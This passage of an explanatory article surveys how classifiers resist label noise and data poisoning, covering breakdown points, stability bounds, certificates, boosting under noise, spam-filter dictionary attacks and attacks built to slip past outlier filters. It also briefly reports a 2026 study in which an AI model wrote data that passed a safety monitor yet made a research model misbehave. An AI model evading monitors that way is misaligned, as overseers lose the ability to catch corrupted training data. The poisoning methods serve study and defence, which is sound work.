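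The cap makes training harder. The hinge and logistic losses are convex, so their average has no separate valleys where a learner can get stuck. The average ramp loss can have many. Suppose training starts at f(x) = 2, which assigns everything to A. The A points have no loss and the B points are all at the ceiling, so a small change to w or b doesn't change the loss. A learner that improves its rule in small steps stays there with a total loss of 5, although the correct rule would have a loss of 1. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) describes the same trade-off and notes that non-convex losses need specialised training algorithms.

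Under a convex loss, a training point's pull on the classifier is unlimited only when the inputs are unbounded. Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, give conditions under which classifiers with convex losses have a bounded influence function. Inputs are bounded when, for instance, pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that a 28-by-28 image treated as a vector has a length of at most 28. That bound may be too large to help much, since Biggio and colleagues badly damaged a support vector machine with a single altered digit.

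### Breakdown when the output is a class

By the standard definition, an estimator breaks down if its estimate can go to infinity. This is the wrong test for a classifier, because multiplying w and b by a million changes none of its labels. On the ten clean points, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because a steeper rule always has a slightly lower loss. Its coefficients go to infinity, yet it labels every point correctly.

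Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that when classes overlap, added outliers cannot send logistic regression's coefficients to infinity, but two well-chosen outliers per input variable can shrink the slopes towards zero. They also added one mislabelled point to a medical dataset of 39 observations and moved it further and further from the rest. The slopes shrank towards zero and accuracy fell close to 50%, no better than guessing.

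Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, proposed measuring the direction of w instead of its length. Their angular breakdown point is the smallest fraction of replaced examples that can turn w at least 90° away from its true direction. In one simulation, they drew 100 examples from each of two overlapping classes and replaced one example with an outlier about 240 standard deviations away. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and the boosting method AdaBoost all had error rates of about 45%, compared with 16% for the best possible rule, even though their coefficients stayed finite.

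One bad example is provably always enough to turn a linear classifier at least 90° from the true direction if its loss is unbounded and falls as the margin rises. As the example moves away, any rule that puts it on the wrong side incurs an enormous loss, so the learner has to choose a direction that puts it on the right side. An attacker can place the example so that all of those directions are that far from the true one.

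If the loss is capped at C, an attacker must replace at least nδ/(4C) of the n training examples to reverse the learned rule, where δ is the gap in average training loss between the best rule overall and the best rule that points the wrong way. For the ten clean points and a ramp loss capped at 1, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.25, so one replacement is not enough. With a slight penalty on large w, the actual number is three. The guarantee assumes that the learner finds the rule with the lowest loss, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when training gets stuck on a different rule.

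The angular definition also misses failures that don't change the classifier's direction. If an attacker adds a point at −6,000,000 to class A, the mean of A drops to about −1,000,000 and the cut to about −500,000. The classifier then assigns every clean point to B, but it still places A on the left and B on the right, so there is no angular breakdown. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines breakdown by a chosen error rate rather than by geometry.

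### Stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much the loss on any input can change when one training example changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines several versions, the strictest of which is uniform stability. A learner has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes its loss on any possible example by at most β. Replacing an example is one removal and one addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

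Penalizing large w helps keep β small. For hinge loss with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², Binghamton University's *Algorithmic Stability* gives β = C²/(λn), where C, for a linear rule, is the maximum input length. With C = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000 training examples, β is 0.01, so replacing one training example changes the hinge loss on a test example by at most 0.02. A prediction is correct as long as its hinge loss is below 1. A prediction with an initial loss of 0.2 therefore stays correct after 39 replacements, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it stays correct after 100, which is only 1% of the training set.

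Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted to predict test error from training data, so they also define weaker versions that average over random examples. These are poor measures of robustness to an attacker, who would choose the most damaging example. A strong penalty also pulls f(x) towards zero, which leaves even correct predictions with a loss close to 1. This may help explain why Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, found that adding such a penalty did not help against attacks on single inputs.

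### Worst-case test error

A more direct measure is the highest test error that an attacker can cause by corrupting the training set within a given budget. If the attacker has a single target, the measure is instead the share of test inputs that the classifier would get wrong after training on at least one of the possible corrupted sets. Gao and colleagues define this second measure formally. It is never lower than the first, because the attacker can choose a different corruption for each input.

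The table shows both measures for the small example. The test set is the ten clean points, and points can be added to either class, up to the budget.

| Points added | Means, one attack on all inputs | Means, separate attack on each input | Medians, one attack on all inputs | Medians, separate attack on each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
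| 5 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Adding just two points, 33 to class A and −19 to class B, makes the mean rule misclassify every clean point. The class means move to 8 and 6, so the cut stays at 7 but the labels the rule assigns to each side are swapped.

Gao and colleagues also attacked real classifiers one input at a time. The more accurate methods, especially convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Gao and colleagues suggest that a flexible model fits individual training examples more closely, which makes its prediction for a particular input easier to corrupt. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness.

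### Certificates for single predictions

A certificate is a proof that no corruption within the budget can change a stated result, such as the label of a single input. In the small example, each of the first four points added to either class moves the median rule's cut by at most 0.25. An input at 7.4 is therefore certain to stay in B after one addition, which can move the cut only to 7.25, but not after two, which can move the cut to 7.5. An input at 8.1 is certain to stay in B after four additions, because they can move the cut only to 8.

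In practice, the defender has only a training set that an attacker may already have poisoned. If the attacker may have added up to four points, the defender has to check every way of removing up to four, because one of the resulting sets is the clean one. If training on each of these sets gives the same label, training on the clean data would too. For the median rule on these ten points, removals happen to move the cut by the same amounts as additions, so the certificates for 7.4 and 8.1 stay the same. Larger datasets have too many subsets to try, so practical certificates depend on learners whose structure allows a shortcut, such as a vote among separately trained classifiers.

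Most certificates guarantee only that the label would not change, and an unchanged label may still be wrong. Balcan and colleagues' robustly-reliable learner certifies that a prediction is correct if the attacker stays within the budget and the true rule belongs to a known class. This guarantee is of little use if the class is flexible enough to fit almost any labels. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) addresses this by having the learner report two complexity levels with each prediction, so that the guarantee can depend on how complicated the true rule is.

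### What a claim of robustness covers

The claim "this classifier is robust to 1% poisoning" could be about a learner, a dataset or a prediction, and evidence for one kind of claim may not support the others.

A claim about a learner covers all suitable training sets, or nearly all of them. For example, Gao and colleagues proved that if a class of rules can be learned from clean data, it can also be learned with certificates against targeted poisoning, as long as the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the attacker controls a fixed share, linear classifiers can be wrong on almost every targeted input for some distributions. Guarantees like the first usually hold with high probability over the draw of the data and for most test inputs, so they may not apply to the particular dataset someone has.

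A claim about a dataset covers one training set and every corruption of it within the budget. In the example, the median rule trained on the ten clean points is robust to four added points. If class B moves from 9–13 to 6–10, the breakdown point of each median is still 1/2, but three added points can move the cut from 5.5 to 6.25 and misclassify the point at 6. The same learner is less robust on this dataset because the classes are closer together.

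A certificate for a prediction covers only one training set and one input, but certificates for many predictions can together give a lower bound on accuracy over a test set. If 90 of 100 test predictions are correct and certified, no attack within the budget can lower accuracy on that test set below 90%. Any new input needs its own certificate.

### Constant classifiers and nearest neighbours

A classifier that always predicts the same class is useless, but it is perfectly robust by nearly all of these measures. No training example influences it, its uniform stability constant is zero, and each of its predictions is certified against any amount of poisoning. Davies and Gather point out that a constant estimate has a breakdown point of 1 in logistic regression, and that the symmetry requirements that rule out constants when estimating a centre do not rule them out in logistic regression.

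Changing the definition of breakdown can exclude constant estimates. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* suggests counting an estimate as broken when it reaches the edge of its possible values. A constant has only one possible value, so it is broken from the start. But there are less obvious ways to get a high breakdown point without resisting outliers. A learner could compute the ordinary mean and then limit the answer to between minus a million and a million. The result can never go to infinity, so its breakdown point is 1, but a point at 61 shifts it exactly as much as it shifts the ordinary mean.

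For classifiers, a better remedy is to count only predictions that are both certified and correct. The constant classifier then scores 50% on the small example. But if 95% of the mail in an inbox is legitimate, it would still score 95% by letting everything through, so each class should be counted separately.

The one-nearest-neighbour rule is harder to measure this way because it computes no centre that could break down. It gives each input the label of the closest training example. Adding a training example labelled A at 61 changes the labels only of inputs above 37, and the further away the planted example is, the fewer ordinary inputs it affects. Bousquet and Elisseeff describe nearest-neighbour methods as very stable because they are local.

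Yet an attacker can change the label of almost any chosen input by planting one example right next to it. An A planted at 11.5 changes the label of every input between 11.25 and 11.75, which is an eighth of B inputs if they are spread evenly from 9 to 13. With a thousand equal gaps between B examples instead of four, a point planted in one gap changes the label of only 0.05% of them. More data thus makes the rule very robust in overall error, but an input that does not exactly match a training example still has no certificate against even one added point.

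## How resistance to noise and resistance to attack overlap and differ

A guarantee against every corruption within a given limit covers accidents as well as attacks. If no change to any 50 training examples can alter a prediction, 50 accidental errors can't alter it either. But resistance to accidental errors doesn't guarantee resistance to attack, because a learning algorithm can withstand nearly every pattern of errors that chance produces and still fail on the few patterns an attacker would choose.

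A guarantee against poisoning covers accidental errors only if they are the kind of change it allows for. A certificate against 50 added examples, for instance, does not cover 50 flipped labels. Accidents can also involve more changes than the guarantee allows, as when one faulty import mislabels thousands of records.

### The same 110 errors, random or chosen

Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally common cells, each with a true class of A or B. The training set has 11 labelled examples in each cell, 1,100 in all, and the learner gives each cell its majority label. Six wrong labels in a cell are enough to make the learner misclassify it.

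If each label flips with a probability of 10%, the chance that a given cell gets six or more wrong labels is

C(11,6) · 0.1⁶ · 0.9⁵ + … + 0.1¹¹ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. Around 110 labels are wrong, yet only about one training set in 34 has even a single spoiled cell. An attacker with 110 flips puts six in each of 18 cells and has two left over. Random flips would have to hit about 37% of the labels to do as much damage.

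More data widens the gap. With 101 labels per cell and the same 10% rate, random flips almost never spoil a cell. The attacker has 1,010 flips, needs 51 to spoil each cell, and so spoils 19. As the number of labels per cell grows, the attacker's total approaches 20 of the 100 cells, or twice the noise rate, which is the limit for adversarial labels.

The worst-case guarantee that at least 82 cells stay correct after 110 flips also holds when the flips are accidental, but it is a poor guide to how much damage accidental flips usually do. Someone worried only about careless labelling could reject a good learner because of this guarantee.

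### Attackers who cannot see the data

Unlike chance, the attacker in this example concentrates the errors on a few cells and counts the labels before flipping them. Concentrating the errors causes most of the damage. An attacker who has to commit before seeing any data can pick 14 cells and flip each of their labels with a probability of 5/7, which makes 110 flips on average and spoils about 13 cells. With more labels per cell, the number of cells this blind attacker spoils also approaches 20.

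Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved a general version of this in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. Suppose a learner withstands any attacker who must choose the corrupted distribution before the sample is drawn. It can also withstand an attacker who sees the whole sample if it is trained on a random subset of a much larger training set. The attacker can tailor the corruption to the large set but not to the subset, because nobody knows in advance which examples the subset will contain.

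The proof requires a training set of order n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, where n is the number of examples the learner originally used, d is the number of ways the attacker can alter each example, and ε is the permitted difference in the learner's behaviour. For a learner that uses 1,000 examples, n⁴ is a trillion, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical method. Some increase is unavoidable. In one task that Blanc and Valiant describe, estimating how many values a uniform distribution can take, an attacker who deletes examples after seeing them roughly squares the number of examples needed.

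Researchers have concluded that keeping a dataset secret adds little robustness. A blind attacker, who cannot see the training sample, still knows the data distribution and the learner and can use that knowledge to target the attack, so the attack is not equivalent to random noise.

### Learners that use only averages

Every learner has a little resistance to both noise and attack. Blanc and colleagues point out that if a learner needs m examples and the fraction of bad examples is far below 1/m, its sample will probably contain none. Learners that rely only on averages can tolerate a much larger fraction.

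In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns described a learner that has no access to individual examples. It chooses a yes-or-no property and receives an estimate, accurate to within t, of how often a random labelled example has that property. For a spam filter, the property might be that an email contains the word "prize" and is spam. In practice, the estimates come from the training data. Kearns showed that such learners can handle practically every class of rules then known to be efficiently learnable from clean data.

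Random label noise distorts the answers in a predictable way, so the learner can undo the distortion. Let Q be how often the property occurs in the noisy data, and Q′ how often it would occur if every noisy label were reversed. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, give the true frequency as

P = [(1 − η)Q − ηQ′] / (1 − 2η)

Suppose 18% of emails contain "prize" and are spam, while 2% contain it and are legitimate. After 10% of the labels flip, the figures become 16.4% and 3.6%. The formula gives (0.9 × 16.4% − 0.1 × 3.6%)/0.8, which equals the original 18%. If η is unknown, a learner can try a range of values, train once with each, and keep the rule that best matches the noisy labels.

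The correction requires more training examples because dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies sampling errors. The number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 times as many as without noise when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 times at 40% and 2,500 times at 49%.

Deliberate corruption needs a different defence, the margin of error t. Replacing a fraction β of the examples with anything at all changes the frequency of a yes-or-no property by at most β. If β plus the sampling error stays below t, every answer is still acceptable and the learner works as it would on clean data. This argument depends on bounded quantities, because a point at 61 adds only one to a count but can move a mean a long way.

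Defences against noise and defences against attack differ greatly in strength. Aslam and Decatur describe a simple learner for rules that call an input positive only if it has every feature on an unknown list, here drawn from 100 candidates. For each candidate feature, the learner estimates the share of all examples that are positive but lack the feature, and it keeps the feature if that share is close enough to zero. For a target error of 10%, the cutoff is 0.05%.

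With enough data, this learner can tolerate random noise in 40% of the labels, but an attacker can defeat it by replacing one example in a thousand with a positively labeled input that has none of the features. Every feature then looks unnecessary, so the learner drops them all and labels every input positive. Aslam and Decatur also give a better set of queries, whose tolerance depends on the length of the list, not the number of candidates. Kearns and Li's limit, 9.1% for this target error, still applies.

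Hiding the training data from an attacker does not help a learner that uses only averages of the data. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that if such a learner withstands an attacker who cannot see the sample, it also withstands one who can, without modification. They contrast this with a program that checks whether the number of 1s in a sample is a multiple of 100. If the sample is large, an attacker who cannot see it can hardly affect the result, but one who can see it can easily change the count to get the result they want.

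Kearns found that parity rules cannot be learned efficiently from averages alone. A parity rule labels an input by whether it has an odd number of certain features. With clean data, each example gives an equation, and solving the equations reveals the features, but one wrong label can change the solution. Averages don't help, because on uniformly random inputs every wrong parity rule agrees with the labels exactly half the time. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-tolerant learning, the parity problem, and the Statistical Query model*, nevertheless found an efficient noise-tolerant learner for parity rules that involve only a small block of features. Learning from averages alone is therefore not the only way to resist random noise.

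### Random noise that defeats boosting

Many practical learners minimise an average loss with no upper limit, and random label noise alone can mislead them badly. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and similar boosting algorithms, for example, build a classifier as a weighted vote among simple rules. They choose the weights by minimising a convex loss that falls towards zero as the margin grows.

*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) proves that for every convex potential loss and every noise rate between 0 and one half, there is a tiny dataset that the booster learns perfectly from clean labels but half of which it misclassifies when trained with random label noise at that rate. More data would not help, since the proof already gives the booster the exact noisy distribution.

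Their dataset has four positive examples, two of them identical, each described by two numbers. The table shows the result for one version, with the logistic loss and 10% noise. The loss is lowest with a weight of about 2.3 on the first number and 18.8 on the second.

| Example | Copies | Score after training with noise | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.32 | Correct |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | −0.16 | Wrong |
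| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.96 | Correct |

A rule that uses only the first number would classify all four examples correctly. But to give the small examples a confident score of 2.2, it would need a weight of 220, and each copy of (1, 0) with a flipped label would then add a loss of about 220. The booster therefore keeps that weight low and relies on the second number instead. This helps with the example at (0.01, 0.05) but causes the booster to misclassify both copies of (0.01, −0.01).

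The learned rule disagrees with 50% of the noisy labels, compared with 10% for the correct rule. A learner that minimized the number of disagreements would choose the correct rule. The convex loss is a convenient substitute for that count, but here minimizing it gives a much worse rule.

Stopping training early or limiting the total weight in advance does not help. Long and Servedio also tested a larger dataset of 4,000 examples with 21 yes-or-no features, in which a simple majority vote of the features is always right before noise is added. With 10% of labels flipped, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler loss.

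### Is the convex loss to blame?

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later descriptions of this theorem, some of which treat it as a negative result about convex losses in general. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) reply in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the restriction to linear separators is to blame, not the loss or the algorithm.

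The four examples support them. With the same logistic loss, a model that could score each distinct input separately would give all of them a score of about 2.2, the log-odds of a label that is right 90% of the time, and would make no errors. Long and Servedio had themselves observed that the difficulty disappears if the classifier can be any function. The theorem is still a serious warning for linear votes, but it does not show that every learner with a convex loss is fragile.

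Long and Servedio point to other boosters that avoid the problem by sending examples through a branching sequence of simple rules. These boosters provably tolerate any rate of random noise below one half. BrownBoost instead uses a non-convex loss, which lets it stop fitting examples it repeatedly misclassifies. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which this works.

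The theorem does not cover the convex "unhinged" loss, the subject of *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), because this loss never levels off. It equals 1 − u, where u is the margin. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies its average slope by 0.8 and leaves the best direction for the weights unchanged. But that direction can be wrong even without noise. Suppose there are three positive examples, one at (0.1, 1) and two at (0.1, −0.2). The first number alone is enough to classify them all correctly, but minimising the unhinged loss gives weights in the ratio 1 to 2, which misclassify two of the three.

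### Small changes at the time of use

Random and chosen changes to a trained classifier's inputs also differ in their effect, and the difference grows with the number of features. For a linear rule f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest change that reaches the boundary is parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so a random change of length r typically moves the score by r‖w‖/√d. A random change must therefore be about √d times as long to have the same effect.

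The factor √d is 28 for a 28-by-28 image and about 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard showed in 2016 that the same factor applies to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. They also studied an attacker who can choose any change within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor is then √(d/m), so even slight control over the direction helps the attacker.

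A classifier can handle random noise well and still have adversarial examples close by. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The noise vector has a typical length of 2.8, but if the decision boundary is flat, it lies only 0.23 from the original image. With an error rate of one in a million, the boundary would still be only 0.48 away.

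Ford, Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) and found that real image classifiers came close to the prediction for a flat boundary. A more complicated boundary would not solve the problem, because a theorem about normal distributions implies that if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A small error rate in noise is therefore enough to produce adversarial examples, even if the classifier has no special defect.

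In 2009, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found a different connection, between robustness and the penalty on large weights in a support vector machine. Suppose an adversary can move the training inputs by a total distance of at most c. Moving one input by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so the adversary can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. If no linear rule separates the classes perfectly, some example always has a positive loss, and moving that example alone can raise the total by the full c‖w‖. Minimising the worst-case loss is then the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty of c‖w‖.

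This helps explain why the penalty improves accuracy on new inputs, which often resemble slightly displaced training examples. However, it covers only small displacements, not flipped labels or distant points planted in the training data.

### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

The evidence is mixed on whether resistance to noise and resistance to attack overlap. The overlap is closest between resistance to random noise and resistance to small adversarial changes to the same inputs. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images improved resistance to adversarial examples, and that training on adversarial examples improved accuracy in noise. But both kinds of training made classifiers worse at recognising images with simulated fog or altered contrast.

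Resistance to wrong labels seems to be a poor predictor of resistance to backdoors. Khan and Abusaqer's random forest tolerated wrong labels but not backdoors. A vote among trees can outweigh scattered mistakes, but backdoored images all carry the same square and the same label, which gives the trees a consistent pattern to learn.

Ordinary accuracy is a better guide to some kinds of robustness than to others. Vepakomma describes a surprisingly linear relationship between classifiers' accuracy on a standard image test set and their accuracy on a newer set of the same kind. For targeted poisoning, however, Gao and colleagues found that more accurate methods tended to be easier to attack.

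Even simple accidental errors can call for different methods depending on where they occur in the data. Ye's *Robust Machine Learning* compares several outlier-resistant methods for predicting house prices. Least absolute deviations and Huber regression do better than ordinary least squares when some prices are in the wrong unit, but none of the robust methods works well when the wrong unit affects a pollution measurement used as an input. These are regression methods, but the distinction between wrong labels and wrong inputs also applies to classifiers.

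Ye also points out that designers have different goals for outliers and adversarial examples. A learner can often discard a misleading outlier from its training data, but a classifier has to correctly label an adversarial example, which arrives as a normal-looking input.

### Rare but correct examples

Discarding outliers is harmless only if they are errors. Fraudulent card payments are often outliers, as Ye notes, so a filter that removes unusual transactions can remove the fraud examples a detector needs to learn from.

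Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) explains why ignoring outliers can also reduce ordinary accuracy. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of input, each with only one or two training examples. A learner can't tell whether a lone example is mislabelled or belongs to a rare kind, but if there are many rare kinds, ignoring all the lone examples makes the learner less accurate.

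Suppose a set of 10,000 photographs contains 1,000 kinds that appear once and 300 that appear twice. A standard estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that the kinds seen once make up 2 × 300/10,000, or 6%, of future photographs. If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier that uses the label of each single example misclassifies about 10% of future photographs of these kinds. A classifier that ignores those examples and guesses between two classes misclassifies 50%. Ignoring the single examples raises overall error by only 2.4 percentage points, but all of the increase falls on the rare kinds. Feldman used this reasoning to explain why limits on memorisation can hurt small groups more than large ones.

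In a follow-up the same year, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated which training images a neural network had memorised by comparing networks trained with and without them. Removing the memorised images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Many of the memorised images were unusual but useful, although some were mislabelled.

An attacker can exploit a learner that relies on rare examples, because flipping one label is enough to spoil a cell that has only one. Suppose that 50 of the 100 cells have 21 labels each and the other 50 have one each, for a total of 1,100 labels, as before. The table gives the average number of cells that the learner gets wrong.

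| | 10% random flips | 110 chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust single labels** | 5 | 55 |
| **Ignore single labels and guess** | 25 | 35 |

Trusting single labels works much better against accidental errors but much worse against this attacker. The overall error rate may obscure this difference, because the 50 small cells account for only 4.5% of inputs if inputs arrive in the same proportions as the training examples.

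If someone checked the 50 single labels by hand, the learner could safely rely on them, and the attacker could spoil only 10 of the large cells. But in a real dataset, thousands of examples may need checking, and the rarest kinds are often the hardest to label.

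## The argument for designing security in from the start

Whether a learner should trust single labels depends on whether anyone is likely to attack it, and designers usually have to choose before they know. One option is to build for ordinary errors and fix each weakness after someone exploits it, which Biggio and Roli call reactive security. The other is security by design, which means working out what an attacker could do and building the defences before the system goes into use. The case for it has four steps:

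1. Attackers adapt to the defences they know about.
2. Defences fitted to attacks already seen will therefore fail against later ones.
3. A designer can instead build a learner that withstands every attack of a stated kind.
4. The protection is worth its cost.

The evidence for these claims is mixed. Attackers do adapt, but some fitted defences still work well, and protection helps far more on some datasets than on others.

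### How attackers adapt

Spam offers the longest record. Early filters read only text, so in 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside images. Designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortions websites use to keep out bots. According to Biggio and Roli, designers next trained classifiers on the visual features of such images, and image spam declined, though spammers kept inventing other tricks. Reacting eventually worked, but only after users had received large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007.

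Those were evasion attacks, which a spammer can test by sending a message and seeing whether it arrives. Poisoning takes more patience, because it has no effect until the learner retrains. Huang and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on a detector that learns a network's normal traffic patterns, retrains every week, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from those patterns. The attacker adds junk traffic so that a later flood looks normal. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed many more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

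There is less evidence of real poisoning. The suspicious emails that Nelson reproduced had not appeared in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial spam filter.

### One attack or a whole class

Huang and colleagues describe secure learning as a game. The defender chooses a learner, and the attacker then chooses how to corrupt the data, possibly knowing which learner it is. Write R(H, a) for the test error of learner H under attack a. Running a known attack a₁ measures R(H, a₁) and nothing else. Security against a class of attacks 𝒜 is a claim about the worst member of the class:

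max over a in 𝒜 of R(H, a) ≤ r

Trying more attacks can only raise the highest error found, so that error is a lower bound on the worst case. Testing can't rule out a higher error unless it covers every attack in the class.

In the small example (A at 1 to 5, B at 9 to 13), a filter that rejects training values above 60 stops the attack at 61. But a planted point at 59 passes the filter and does the same damage, leaving three of the ten clean points correct. The median rule keeps all ten correct wherever an attacker puts up to four points.

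In Biggio and Roli's version of security by design, designers model the attacker, simulate the most relevant attacks, measure the damage, and add countermeasures where the damage matters. This finds weaknesses earlier than waiting for real attackers would, but it covers only the attacks someone has thought of. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) makes this criticism and proposes bounding the damage from a whole class of attacks instead.

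### A spam filter that tests its training data

Nelson's experiments with SpamBayes are a first test of how much a fitted defence can protect against. SpamBayes marks each message as legitimate, spam or unsure, and its users retrain it regularly on the mail they receive. Nelson drew mail for the experiments from a public research collection of about 92,000 messages.

The damage from a dictionary attack depends on the word list. When attack emails made up 1% of the training messages, an English dictionary caused the filter to misclassify 18% of legitimate mail. The 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups raised this to 37%, because that list includes slang and misspellings that people use in email. An ideal attack with every possible word, which would be too long to send, reached 96%.

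The English dictionary emails are so long that just 204 of them contain seven times as many words as the whole original inbox of 10,000 messages. An attacker can get around a filter on message length by splitting the dictionary among a larger number of shorter messages, so Nelson tried a defence called "reject on negative impact", which measures harm instead. It trains the filter with and without each new message and compares the two versions on a quiz set of messages with known labels. It rejects the message if accuracy drops much more than it does for ordinary messages, with the cutoff set at three standard deviations below the median change.

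The table shows how often the filter recognised legitimate mail, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% contamination. For focused attacks, which aim to block one expected email such as a competitor's bid, the figures cover only the targeted emails.

| Attack | Correct without the defence | Correct with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary: every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
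| Dictionary: words from discussion groups | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary: English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused: attacker knows half the target's words | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused: attacker knows all the target's words | 0% | 21% |

The defence rejected every dictionary message, whichever word list the attacker used. It rejected only 7% of focused messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. According to Nelson, this is because a dictionary message harms so much mail that the damage shows up in the quiz set, while a focused message harms one future email that may not resemble anything in the quiz set.

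The defence worked against variations on the dictionary attack but not against an attack with a different aim. It might do worse against an attacker who set out to beat it, for example by keeping the harm from each message below the cutoff, but Nelson tested it only against the original attacks.

### Outlier filters against attackers who plan for them

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested adaptation directly. They studied five common filters, each of which discards the most suspicious 5% of each class before a linear support vector machine trains on the rest. The filters use different signs of trouble:

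- distance from the centre of the class
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres
- distance from the nearest neighbours
- departure from the main directions in which the data vary
- high loss under a classifier trained on all the data

None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters. The researchers then designed new attacks to evade the filters, adding at most 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The table gives the test error against whichever filter worked best.

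| Dataset | Clean examples | Features | Error without attack | Error with 3% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | Hardly changed |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | 8% |
| Enron emails (spam or legitimate) | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews (positive or negative) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |

The filters were designed to catch odd examples that arise independently, as most accidental errors do. They flag examples that differ from their neighbours. An attacker can evade them by placing several strange examples close together, so that each has similar neighbours.

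An attack from the previous year could raise the error on the Enron emails only to 10% against the filter that discards high-loss examples, because the model fitted the attack's planted examples badly. After Koh and colleagues revised the attack to account for this filter, it raised the error to about 24%. Their fastest adaptive attack needed only 27 seconds on two processor cores to raise the error to 17%.

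Screening has a similar weakness in language model training. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI model with enough attempts could write data that passed a safety monitor and still made a small research model misbehave.

The digits are the exception, because the filters protected them even from attackers who knew exactly what they were facing. Fitted defences therefore don't always fail. But the same filters had also stopped the older attacks on the email data, so a designer couldn't tell from those tests which datasets were safe.

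### A bound that covers every attack

Steinhardt and colleagues had already found a way to tell such datasets apart without trying every attack. Their defender discards all training examples outside an allowed region F and then chooses the rule with the lowest total loss on what remains. Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker plants εn more. Pick any rule θ, and let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean examples. Whatever the attacker plants, the learned rule's average loss on the clean examples is at most

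L(θ) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

where ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of θ on an example with input x and label y. The proof is short. The learner preferred its rule to θ, so the total loss of its rule on clean and planted examples together is no higher than that of θ. The loss of θ on each planted example is no higher than its worst loss anywhere in F. Losses are never negative, so the clean examples alone can't account for more than the total. The formula doesn't mention any particular attack, so it covers all of them.

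In the small example, suppose the filter uses the true class means, 3 and 11, and keeps only training points within 6 of the mean for their label. The rule f(x) = (7 − x)/2 has zero hinge loss on the ten clean points. Its worst loss on any allowed point is 2, for a 9 labelled A or a 5 labelled B. One planted point therefore can't raise the learned rule's total loss on the clean points above 2. Since each misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, the learned rule can misclassify at most two of the ten. Without the filter, a point at 61 labelled A would have a loss of 28 under the same rule, and the bound would no longer rule out misclassifying all ten.

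Every choice of θ gives a valid bound, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest one. When the loss is convex, the search also produces a concrete attack, which can be compared with the bound. On the two image datasets, the gap between them was very small.

They applied this to a filter that combines distance from the true class centres with distance along the line between them. With up to 30 planted examples for every 100 clean ones, they certified test errors of at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the dog and fish photographs. The worst attack they found caused an error of 4%. An attacker who plants 30 examples for every 100 clean ones controls 23% of the training set and, under Kearns and Li's limit, could force an error of 30% on the least favourable distribution. The certified errors are much lower because they apply to particular datasets whose classes lie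 far apart.

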